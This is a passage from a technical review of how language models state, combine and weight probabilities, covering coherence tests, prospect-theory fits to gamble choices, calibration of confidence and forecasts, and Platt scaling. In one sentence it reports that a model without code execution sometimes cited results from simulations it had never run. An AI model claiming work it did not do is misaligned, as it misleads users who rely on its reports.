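The sum of Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive outcomes also exceeded 1, by 0.14. Shrinkage with d = 0.14 would produce the same excess, but it would leave the sum for A and not A at 1. The paper attributes most of both errors to Jev's tendency to agree with whatever single statement the question contains, which is a better explanation because it covers both results.

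Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that would cost the model money whatever happened. Such bets exist whenever a model's stated probabilities break the rules of probability. The researchers tested three models on 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three rules. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, they found Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions together in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

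Seeing its earlier answers evidently helps a model stay consistent with them, but the first answer can still be wrong. A model that says a pump has a 10% chance of failing can follow the rules of probability by saying it has a 90% chance of surviving, even if the true chances are 2% and 98%.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) used a harder rule and questions with exact answers. Each question came with a set of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty pump with three possible faults. In separate conversations, the model stated the chance of an event, the chance of each hidden cause, and the chance of the event given each cause. By the law of total probability, the first answer should equal the average of the chances given each cause, weighted by the stated chances of the causes. In one question, a newspaper had a 25.8% chance of being a careful source. The chance that a factory would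 close was 11.4% if the newspaper was careful and 37.4% if it was not, so the overall chance was 30.7%.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed this equality by 0.08 and 0.12 log-odds on average, or about 2 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed it by 0.37. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26, but a gap of 0.28 persisted across wordings for Gemini and only 0.11 for GLM. Averaging over wordings would therefore help with GLM more than with Gemini. (The persistent gap can exceed the average one because it gives large gaps more weight.)

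The persistent gaps mostly differed from question to question and had little shared direction, so Potash concludes that a fixed correction cannot remove them. This is right about the gaps, but a shared weighting curve could still distort every answer without this rule detecting much of it. In the newspaper question, a log-odds slope of 0.6 would raise the overall chance from 30.7% to 38.0%, an error of 0.33 log-odds. It would also distort the other answers, and the errors would largely cancel out, leaving a gap of only 0.11.

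Comparing the answers with the true chances is a stronger test. When the records stated every probability, the average error in the overall chance was 0.09 log-odds across the seven models. This is evidence that models do not strongly distort chances they can calculate, at least between 10% and 90%, the range of the questions. When the records used phrases such as "usually" instead of numbers, the average error was 0.69, equivalent to mistaking 50% for 67%. Part of that error arises because the phrases do not specify exact probabilities.

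Incoherence is still useful as a warning of error. Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62, and an analyst can measure the gaps without knowing the true probabilities.

### Recovering probabilities of dice rolls from activations

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, used dice to test whether coherence can also help repair a model's probabilities. They asked Gemma 2 9B for an "intuitive probability judgment" on questions such as the chance of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die. Each question was paired with its opposite, in this case the chance of rolling any other number. They used 1,728 pairs for training and 480 for testing, with different combinations of dice in the two sets.

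The researchers wanted to know whether the model's activations held better probabilities than its answers. They trained a small network to compress the activations at the last token of each question into ten numbers and then rebuild the activations from those numbers. The network also had to produce the activations for the opposite question by flipping the sign of the first number and keeping the other nine. It could do this well only if the first number held whatever changes when an event becomes its opposite.

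Log-odds have this property, since logit(1 − p) = −logit(p). The researchers therefore treated the first number as log-odds and converted it to a probability. They never gave the network the true chances or Gemma's stated answers. The table shows the results on the test questions. Incoherence is the average distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1.

| Source of the probability | Incoherence | Correlation with true chance | Mean squared error |
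|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then normalised | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flip task | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Stated for both events together, after reasoning | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Recovery made the probabilities much more coherent but no more accurate. The small rise in squared error was not statistically significant. Normalising, which just divides each of the two stated probabilities by their total, improved coherence at least as much. For Llama 3.1 8B on the training questions, recovery reduced incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07, but squared error rose significantly, from 0.097 to 0.113.

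The method's main limitation is that coherence does not determine how extreme the probabilities should be. The pair 9% and 91% is as coherent as 2% and 98%. The sign-flip rule removes the shift c from the straight line in log-odds but does not determine the slope g, which an analyst needs to undo an inverse S. The slope comes instead from the researchers' assumptions about how widely the first number varies and how to convert it.

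It also does not determine which end of its scale means "likely". With activations from layer 25 of the model, the scale came out reversed, and the recovered probabilities had a correlation of −0.76 with the true chances on the training questions.

One simple repair is guaranteed not to raise the squared error. If a model states a for an event and b for its opposite, the repair replaces a with (1 + a − b)/2 and b with (1 + b − a)/2. This splits the discrepancy equally and gives the closest pair that sums to 1. The true chances also sum to 1, so the new pair is always at least as close to them as the old one. Dividing by the total can instead raise the error. For example, it turns 0% and 50% into 0% and 100%, which is worse if the true chances are 40% and 60%. Gemma's average incoherence was 0.137, so splitting the discrepancy would have reduced its squared error by at least 0.005, to about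 0.088 or less.

Even that would leave a typical error of almost 30 percentage points. Changing the prompt helped more. When the prompt gave Gemma both questions together and let it reason before answering, its squared error fell to 0.07. The researchers made both changes at once, so the result does not show which one reduced the error.

They also trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the true log-odds. It was almost perfect on the training questions but failed on the test questions, where its predictions had a correlation of −0.13 with the truth. A correction fitted to known answers may therefore fail on new questions, even when those are also about dice.

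A correlation of 0.73 and a squared error of 0.093 do not determine how stated and true probabilities are related. Shrinkage or an inverse S, combined with random scatter, could produce both figures. So could faulty arithmetic unrelated to a weighting curve.

### Problems the model can calculate

Current models do much better when they can work out the answer. Filbry and colleagues invented a world with eight protein classes, where experiments give clues about an unknown protein's class. The prompt included every probability needed to calculate the chance of each class. Without reasoning, newer models often identified the most likely class but stated a probability for it that was too high or too low. Shrinkage alone would only make that probability too low. With reasoning on, the models' probabilities were almost exactly right, and the remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes.

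A harder version of the task had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose simulation as the method, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. With Python, its probabilities came close to the correct ones. These errors have little in common with noisy encoding, and fitting a curve to them could not replace the missing calculation.

Jhang tested whether models handle small probabilities correctly when the prompt gives them as numbers. In one set of problems, a test detects 90% of cases of a condition and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. If the base rate is 1%, a positive result means an 8.3% chance that the condition is present. Other versions had base rates of 10% and 30%. A model that distorted the 1% base rate with a log-odds slope of 0.6 would treat it as 6% and answer 36%.

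In all six model configurations, the log-odds of the model's stated probability rose almost one for one with the log-odds of the base rate, and the errors were small. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model with its reasoning mode off, did well.

The problem was harder for small models when it was worded as a story. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o mini's answers were off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 30. Because the story contained the same kind of information, the models probably had trouble combining the numbers rather than perceiving them.

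### Estimates that depend on recent examples

Models cannot solve every task by calculation. BayesBench, a set of estimation tasks that Ma and colleagues gave to nine models, is the closest test of whether recent examples shift a model's estimates. The models estimated lengths, positions, distances and durations rather than probabilities, although a marker's position on a line, like a probability, ranges from 0 to 1. Each prompt included earlier trials from the same session, and sessions covered different but overlapping ranges of values.

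The simplest Bayesian account of these estimates is

estimate = (1 − w) × true value + w × expected value

where w is the weight on the prior. If the expected value is 0.5, this is the shrinkage line with w = 2d.

The researchers altered the tasks in five ways that should raise w, to rule out a fixed habit of answering near the middle. Two of the changes blurred the images, and one gave the model a longer history of up to 20 earlier trials. The other two changed the instructions, either telling the model to behave like a Bayesian observer or giving it the range of the last ten values. For each change, a model gained a point if w rose or stayed the same and lost a point if it fell, so its total score over three tasks could range from −15 to 15.

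Gemma 3 4B and Phi 4 Multimodal were exceptions to the general trend, scoring fairly well despite poor accuracy. When the instructions gave a deliberately wrong range, the models moved their estimates toward it, so their errors tended to grow. This supports the prediction that context can pull estimates, but a model that simply used the range as a hint would do the same. The score also doesn't depend on how far w moved, so it cannot show whether the pull was as strong as the theory requires.

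A model can be accurate on one task and still combine evidence poorly. GPT-5 Mini answered the text version of a maze problem almost perfectly, so there was no pull toward the prior to measure. But when it had both the text and an image of the maze, it gave too much weight to the less reliable image.

### Numbers for probability words

Psychologists have measured what probabilities people usually mean by phrases such as "unlikely", which have no true value. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compared the numbers that 19 models gave for eleven such phrases with averages from 20 studies of people. If models had an inverse S relative to people, they would give higher numbers than people do for phrases like "unlikely" and lower numbers for phrases like "likely".

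Models gave higher numbers than people did for both positive and negative phrases. This looks more like an upward shift (the c in the log-odds line) than a flatter slope. The increase was about 2 percentage points larger for negative phrases, which would flatten the curve slightly, but the evidence for that difference was borderline. The largest difference between models and people was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

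People's averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to only 85%, while the models' add up to almost 96%. The models' higher numbers are therefore more coherent as a pair, so not every difference from people should be treated as an error.

Models placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly at 0, 50 and 100. An inverse-S curve also has no error at these points, but the match is poor evidence for one because the prompt had already defined 0 as something that will definitely not happen, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as something that will definitely happen.

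Converting a number to a phrase also loses information, and as with rounding, no formula can recover it. The researchers gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked for the number that the phrase represents. On average, GPT-5.5's final number was 4.5 percentage points from the original, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. Mistral 7B's was 27 points away, slightly worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50. An error of 4.5 points matters little for a chance of 40%, but it is more than twice the pump's 2%.

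Because of the upward shift, when a model describes a pump failure as "unlikely", readers will tend to infer a lower probability than the one the model assigns to that word.

### The gap below 5%

Evidence is scarcest for small probabilities like the pump's 2%. Potash kept the true chances between 10% and 90%. Jhang used a base rate of 1%, but the smallest correct answer was 8.3%, so the problems tested how models use a small probability rather than whether they state one accurately.

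Models can also understate small chances, which an inverse S would overstate. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet what percentage of nurses perform surgery. The models answered exactly 0% in 99% to 100% of trials. The true figure is presumably tiny, and may depend on what counts as surgery, but shrinkage would have produced an answer above it. If a model rounds a small chance down to zero, inversion cannot restore it, because a curve with no error at 0 maps 0 back to 0.

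The dice questions include some small chances, such as a total of 6 on two 16-sided dice, which has a chance of 5 in 256, or about 2%. But an overall squared error gives almost no information about the answers to such questions. Answering 10% instead of 2% adds only 0.0064 to the squared error on that question, while Gemma's average over all test questions was 0.093. To find an inverse S, researchers would have to group the answers by true chance and look separately at those for the smallest chances.

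A current model with reasoning on would probably just calculate 5/256. A better test of noisy encoding would copy the human dot experiments by showing the model a picture with too many dots to count, 2% of them black. Researchers could blur the picture to add noise, change the earlier examples to shift the prior, and include pictures with no black dots. For those pictures, shrinkage predicts a positive answer, while an inverse S predicts zero.

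## How language models weigh given chances when choosing between gambles

Researchers test prospect theory on a language model by asking it to choose between gambles, with every probability stated in the prompt. Because the model does not have to estimate these probabilities, a weighting function fitted to its choices describes how it uses them, not how it would estimate the probability of an event.

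### Estimating a weighting parameter

Most of these studies use Tversky and Kahneman's formula,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1 there is no distortion. Values somewhat below 1 give an inverse-S curve, and values above 1 make small chances count for less than they should. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of γ for people were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed for a study in Vietnam. In one pair, the safer option, K, is a 30% chance of $40 and a 70% chance of $10. The riskier option, U, is a 10% chance of $93 and a 90% chance of $5. K pays $19 on average and U pays $13.80.

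If each extra dollar is worth the same, a gamble's value is its smaller prize plus w(p) times the difference between the prizes. With γ = 0.6, the 10% chance gets a weight of 0.188 and the 30% chance gets 0.316:

K = 10 + 0.316 × 30 = 19.5

U = 5 + 0.188 × 88 = 21.5

A chooser with this γ takes U, although K pays more on average. One choice shows only that γ is below some limit, so the researchers vary U's larger prize from $68 to $1,700 over 14 pairs. Someone who maximises the average payoff switches from K to U when the prize reaches $150, and someone with γ = 0.6 switches at $83.

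### Curvature and randomness

A switch at $83 can come from distorted probabilities or from how the chooser values money. Prospect theory usually models the value of a gain of x dollars as x^σ. A chooser with σ = 1.7, who values large prizes more than proportionally, switches at $83 without distorting probabilities.

A second series of lotteries distinguishes between the two explanations. In this series, K is a 90% chance of $40 and a 10% chance of $30, and U is a 70% chance of a larger prize and a 30% chance of $5. The chooser with σ = 1.7 takes U in every pair, including the first, where the larger prize is $54. The chooser with γ = 0.6 takes U only when that prize is at least $68.

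Many experiments lack this kind of contrast. *Theory as data compression* (2026) points out that a model's flexibility depends on the lotteries as well as on its formulas. Suppose every gamble pays either one prize or nothing, and the weighting function is a two-parameter version of Prelec's, exp(−δ(−ln p)^a). The gamble's cash value, as a share of the prize, is then

exp(−(δ/σ)(−ln p)^a)

We can therefore use cash values to estimate the ratio δ/σ, but not δ or σ separately. A chooser who weights all chances too low gives the same answers as one who values each extra unit of money less than the last.

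Another difficulty is that the choice rule Wang and colleagues use has no parameter for how randomly a model chooses. They assume that the probability of choosing K is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is K's value minus U's. In the pair with the $1,700 prize, U pays $155 more on average, so with σ = 1 the rule predicts that a model will almost never choose K. A model that maximised the average payoff but answered at random one time in five would still choose K 10% of the time. The fit can accommodate those choices by lowering σ, since σ = 0.5 predicts K 12% of the time. The researchers interpret their σ estimates, most of which lie between 0.4 and 0.6, as risk aversion, but the estimates may partly reflect noise.

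### Unstable estimates

Wang and colleagues gave each pair to seven models 256 times. They told most models to answer without reasoning, and let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but not calculate expected values. The average error in the table is the gap between the predicted and actual share of K choices. The pseudo-R² measures improvement over random guessing, where 0 means no improvement.

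| Model | γ with numbers | Average error | Pseudo-R² | γ with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 1.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

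The researchers call a fit reliable if the average error is at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. The fits for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B fail this test. Qwen2.5 7B passes, but its γ of 3.65 would mean that it treats a 10% chance as 0.03%. Its fitted values predict that it chooses K 67% of the time whether U's prize is $68 or $1,700. A model that mostly ignored the prize and mildly preferred K would produce the same fit, so the high γ is weak evidence of underweighting. The same applies to GPT-5 Mini, whose fitted values imply nearly the same behaviour.

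The last column shows the results when Wang and colleagues replaced the percentages in both options with phrases such as "very unlikely". To match each phrase to a percentage for each model, they offered the model a choice between a chance of $100 stated as a percentage and one described by the phrase, and looked for the percentage at which it chose each equally often. They then used those percentages to fit prospect theory again. In three of the five models, γ rose from below 1 to above 1.

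The researchers conclude that models respond differently to a chance stated in words than to the equivalent number. This is probably right, but some of the phrases were poor equivalents. Qwen2.5 7B put "likely" at 5% and "unlikely" at 20%, and "somewhat likely" replaced 10% for two of the models. Some of the change in γ may therefore come from errors in matching phrases to numbers.

### Reasoning and conversational models

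Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three basic choices:

- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

They also turned each gain into a loss, swapped the order of the options and varied whether they asked for an explanation.

Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly took the option with the higher average payoff. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always does so. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Chat, the correlation was below 0.5, and swapping the options often changed their answers. Neither group closely resembled people, whose choices correlated at no more than 0.42 with any leading model's. Comparisons between open models that differ mainly in their later training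 suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups.

Ge and colleagues described these choices by fitting σ, γ and two measures of decisiveness, one for gains and one for losses. This avoids the problem with randomness in the other study. They estimated γ at 0.81 for both GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, 0.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.79 for people. The fit for GPT-5.1 was almost perfect, with a correlation of 1.00 between predicted and actual choices.

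It is unclear whether GPT-5.1 overweights small chances, because two versions of prospect theory fitted its choices about equally well with opposite results. In the main fit, γ was 0.81, which gives a 2% chance a weight of 4.1%, about as much overweighting as people show. In a slightly different version, with one measure of decisiveness and a separate parameter for loss aversion, γ was 1.16, which gives the same chance a weight of 1.1%. The main fit's 95% confidence interval, from 1.14 to 1.22, also excludes its own estimate of 0.81.

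This happens because three choices cannot determine the parameters. An agent with σ = 1 and γ = 1 always chooses the gamble with the higher average payoff. Agents with σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, or with σ = 1.33 and γ = 1.16, make the same three choices, because the curvature in how they value money offsets their distortion of probabilities. Those last two pairs are the values fitted to GPT-5.1, so its choices are consistent with no distortion. Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates. The divide between the two groups of models is much better supported, because it rests on the choices themselves.

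### When neither theory fits

A parameter also means little if the theory behind it describes the choices badly. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025), Gemma 2 9B, the model from the dice experiment, chose between gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, the researchers kept the gamble it had chosen and replaced the other with a random new one. Over 3,000 choices, the gambles Gemma preferred stayed longest, which gave a map of its preferences.

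They drew this map on a triangle whose corners are the three certain payoffs. Expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome's value by its true probability, predicts that equally appealing gambles lie on straight, parallel lines. The 1992 version of prospect theory, called cumulative prospect theory, predicts curves that fan out. Gemma's map resembled neither pattern.

The researchers made the comparison by eye and drew prospect theory's prediction for only one set of values, with γ = 0.52, so other values might have matched better. Still, the results depended heavily on how Gemma was asked. When it stated the most it would pay for each gamble, the resulting map was much coarser than the one from its choices.

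### How far the estimates spread

Other fits show less distortion, especially when the model can reason. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) asked GPT-4o to think step by step and name the smallest sum it would accept instead of a gamble. Its answers were almost identical to the gambles' average payoffs, and its weighting parameters were statistically indistinguishable from 1. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study by Ross and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo underweighted small chances and overweighted large ones.

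Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a nearly straight weighting curve for the small model Qwen3-4B with reasoning on. When the model was told to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and the fitted curve gave even high probabilities a low weight. The model may still have read the probabilities as accurately as before, because any refusal to gamble has to affect the fit. Here it affected both the weighting curve and the curvature of the utility function for money.

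Estimates for a single model can also vary between studies. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, fitted γ separately for gains and losses in a compressed version of Qwen2.5 32B. They obtained 1.00 for gains and 0.80 for losses, whereas Wang and colleagues obtained a single value of 0.87. When the prompt gave the model a name and gender, γ for losses fell to 0.70, whether the name was Joseph or Kelly. The fit was worse for losses (R² = 0.61) than for gains (R² = 0.87).

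A prompt can give the model a gamble's expected value, so that the model doesn't have to work it out. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked models to compare a gamble with seven sure amounts, and their example prompt states the gamble's expected value. A model that copies this figure looks free of distortion without having weighed the probability. The fitted curvature for gains was about 1.005 for OLMo-2 7B, almost exactly the straight line that copying would produce, and about 1.22 for Llama 3 8B.

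Some results are evidence against an inverse S. In a game with red and blue boxes, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all the tested models treated high chances as higher than they were and low chances as lower, more strongly than people did.

The most recent models mostly choose the option with the higher average payoff. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five models including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash took a gamble in 94% to 99.9% of cases when it paid more on average than the sure option. When it paid less, they took it in 0.2% to 10% of cases. Prospect theory was still the best fit for eight of the nine models tested, partly because it can capture a preference for the sure option when the averages are equal. A better fit therefore does not mean that a model distorts probabilities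 much.

### Chances described and chances experienced

People tend to underweight rare events when they learn the chances from experience, but overweight them when the chances are stated. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

Small samples explain part of it. If 2% of pumps fail, a record of 20 pumps has no failures 67% of the time, and a record of 100 has none 13% of the time. Most people who see only 20 pumps therefore have no reason to think about failure. The rest see a failure rate of at least 5%.

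Experience also has effects that no fixed weighting curve can describe. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports that people's sensitivity to a rare event is lowest about three trials after it happens and highest 12 to 15 trials after. The language models tested also chose as if they underweighted rare events when learning from feedback, although their learning differed from people's in other ways.

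Ge and colleagues tested a format between description and experience, showing the models a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs at once instead of stating the probabilities. The leading reasoning models changed little, and their fitted γ was between 0.99 and 1.00. Conversational models moved much further from the best average payoff, especially with the shorter histories. Their γ ranged from 0.72 to 0.98, which suggests that they somewhat overweighted small chances rather than underweighting them, as is usual in experience. But these fits were poor, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.58 between predicted and actual choices.

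A model given a list of payoffs in a prompt can count the outcomes, so the task is not quite the same as learning from experience. For example, it can count the failures in a maintenance log that an engineer pastes in. If it counts correctly, its main problem is that the log may contain no failures even when failure is possible, and no weighting curve fitted to stated chances could correct for that.

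### From gambles to stated probabilities

A γ fitted to choices between gambles with given chances does not show how well a model estimates an unknown chance. A model can calculate that a 2% risk of losing $1,000 costs $20 on average, yet estimate a pump's chance of failing at 10% when it is really 2%, because it has little information about pumps. Another model could estimate the 2% correctly but choose a different insurance policy when the order of the options changes.

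*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they had stated. This does not show that the stated chances were accurate, because a model can act consistently on a wrong estimate. Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that choices and judgments of risk may depend on partly different processing in Gemma. Layer 39 was the most effective for changing its choices between gambles, and layer 8 for changing its ratings of how risky various activities are.

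A model's behaviour in lotteries may not carry over to other decisions. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) scored 54 models on lotteries, on questionnaires about risk and on the advice they gave about real dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. Questionnaire scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery scores did not. The study also found a similar pattern in experiments with 547 people. Its lottery score measures overall willingness to gamble rather than γ, but γ is estimated from the same kind of choice.

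An analyst should therefore not use a weighting curve from gambles to correct stated probabilities. For example, if GPT-5.1 put the pump's chance of failing at 10%, inverting the curve with γ = 0.81 would lower the figure to 6%, while inverting the one with γ = 1.16 would raise it to 13%.

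## Confidence in answers, forecasts of events, and recalibration

To correct stated probabilities, an analyst has to compare them with outcomes. Researchers have done this mainly in two settings, and they report errors in opposite directions. Language models' confidence in their own answers to questions is often too high, while several researchers have found that the models' forecasts of future events stay too close to 50%.

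### Sure of answers, cautious about events

Dai and Wang's results on round numbers are some of the clearest recent evidence of overconfidence. When GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence, it was right 85% of the time. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94 and those of 85% are 1.73, so its stated log-odds were 1.7 times as large as they should have been. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently stated 100% and was often wrong when it did. A straight-line correction in log-odds cannot fix those answers, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite and remain so when multiplied by any positive slope.

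The main evidence for hedging comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a forecasting system built around OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The paper describes forecasts of 0.6 for events with a true probability of about 0.85, and forecasts of 0.95 for events that were certain. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings of the model's answers causes the hedging. Changing the prompt did little to prevent it.

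Their two published examples are less convincing. In one, o3 gave an index of US corporate bonds a 60% chance of rising over a month. The index did rise, but o3 had estimated that it rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was a reasonable forecast. In the other, o3 gave the swimmer César Cielo a 97% chance of keeping his 50-metre freestyle world record for another month. Its estimate of the weekly risk implied about 99.4%, and it wrote that it had lowered its figure from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". This was hedging, but the month included the Paris Olympics, and swimmers often break records at major meets, so some reduction made sense.

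The scores over many questions are better evidence. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of their system's forecasts by different constants, and 2.27 gave the best Brier score. The original log-odds were therefore less than half the size that scored best.

### One curve for both errors

A single straight line in log-odds with no shift cannot produce both errors. Turning 85% into 95% requires a slope g of 1.7, while a best correction of 2.27 implies a slope of 1/2.27, or 0.44. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from GPT-5.2 and the second from a system built on o3, and different models may have different curves.

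An upward shift comes closer. With g = 1 and c = 1.21, the line turns 85% into 95%, which makes the model overconfident in its answers. It also turns 2% into 6% and 10% into 27%, which looks like hedging on unlikely events. If most questions concern unlikely events, an analyst could easily mistake this shift for a pull toward the middle.

But a shift alone cannot explain the errors in Alur and colleagues' data. A shift would also raise the forecasts for likely events, so a forecast of 70% would be too high, and in their data such forecasts were too low. Moving forecasts away from 50% improved the Brier score most for those between 60% and 80%, and next most for those between 20% and 40%, so the system hedged on both sides of 50%.

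The two tasks also differ because a model that rates its answer has first chosen that answer, and no curve describes this difference. Suppose two answers each have a 50% chance of being right, and random error leads the model to put one at 60% and the other at 40%. The model gives the answer it put at 60% and is right half the time, so its average confidence is 10 points too high. When the question names the event in advance, the same error raises the estimate as often as it lowers it, and the average forecast stays at 50%.

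Part of the disagreement between the two literatures could come from averaging. Alur and colleagues' forecasts combine ten runs, whereas a rating of an answer often comes from a single response. Random error makes single reports look overconfident when an analyst groups them by stated value, as Erev and colleagues showed for people, and averaging removes much of that error.

### Evidence counts for more than it should

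A model that compressed every probability it stated would also seem to respond too weakly to new evidence. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, found the opposite. They gave models 4,975 problems from four reasoning benchmarks and asked for a probability for each candidate answer. They then supplied outside evidence, such as a verifier's scores or the relevance of retrieved text, and asked again. The main models were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers fitted the equation

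log q′(i) = α · [log q(i) + log b(i)] + c

where q(i) is the stated probability of answer i before the evidence, q′(i) is its probability afterwards, and b(i) is the strength of the evidence for it. With α = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and c only makes the probabilities sum to 1. A value below 1 compresses the result toward equal probabilities, and a value above 1 amplifies the differences.

The pooled estimate of α was 1.163, and the equation explained 76% of the variation in the log-probabilities. Suppose a model first puts two answers at 60% and 40%, and the evidence favours the first by two to one. Bayes' rule gives odds of 1.5 × 2 = 3 for the first answer, or 75%. With α = 1.163, the odds become 3.59, or 78%. The estimate was above 1 on every benchmark, from 1.05 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, to 1.26 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On problems held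 out of the fit, the prediction error was 23% lower than a simple baseline's when α could vary, and 15% lower when α was fixed at 1.

How far this counts as overreaction depends on b, which the researchers constructed themselves. If evidence favours an answer by three to one but the score records it as two to one, a model that correctly moves from 50% to 75% will have an α of about 1.6. Farmer and colleagues found that their estimates changed with the scaling of the evidence, and they treat α as a description of a particular set-up, not a fixed property of a model.

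Their calibration results make real overreaction more plausible. With ordinary prompting, α was 1.03, the expected calibration error was 0.11 and the Brier score was 0.18. With deliberately strong evidence scores, α was 1.26, the calibration error was 0.21 and the Brier score was 0.30. In two set-ups between these, the calibration error and Brier score also rose with α. The researchers rightly avoid calling the link causal, because there were only four set-ups and they differed in the evidence as well as in α.

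The equation relates a model's stated probabilities to each other, not to true chances, so a distortion could still be present both before and after the evidence. But the equation is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to compress probabilities. If models amplify evidence, that would help explain why they are too sure of their answers.

### Platt scaling as the inverse of a slope

If a model should state p but states q instead, and the distortion is a straight line in log-odds with slope g and shift c, the inversion formula can be written as

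logit p = (1/g) · logit q − c/g

This is a straight line in log-odds, the form that Platt scaling uses. Platt scaling with slope 1/g and shift −c/g therefore removes the distortion completely, but only if p alone determines q. When reports also scatter at random, the slope that best predicts outcomes is smaller than 1/g, and it can be below 1 even if g is 1.

Alur and colleagues used a slope of √3, about 1.73, with no shift. This slope would exactly undo a distortion with g = 0.577, which raises a true 2% to 9.6%, almost the figure the engineer received for the pump. The table shows how the slope changes three forecasts.

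| Stated probability | Log-odds | Log-odds × √3 | Scaled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −1.47 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −3.81 | 0.022 |
| 0.02 | −3.89 | −6.74 | 0.0012 |

The same slope lowers a probability of 0.30 by a factor of 1.6 and one of 0.02 by a factor of 17. If the engineer's model had correctly stated a risk of 2%, or 1 in 50, scaling would change the stated risk to about 1 in 850.

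The penalty for that mistake depends on the scoring rule. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so lower is better, as with the Brier score.

| | Stating 0.02 | Stating 0.0012 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the pump fails | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Brier score if it does not fail | 0.0004 | 0.000001 |
| Log score if the pump fails | 3.91 | 6.74 |
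| Log score if it does not fail | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Average Brier score if the true chance is 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |
| Average log score if the true chance is 2% | 0.098 | 0.136 |

If 2% was the correct probability, scaling worsens the average Brier score by less than 2% but the average log score by 39%. Among 1,000 pumps that a model gives a 2% chance of failure, scaling improves the Brier score if fewer than 11 fail, but it improves the log score only if fewer than 7 fail.

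An average Brier score is a weak test of how scaling affects forecasts of rare events, because most of the gain or loss comes from forecasts nearer 0.5. Alur and colleagues point out that moving a correct forecast from 0.995 to 0.999 improves its Brier score by only 0.000024.

### Three tests on forecasts

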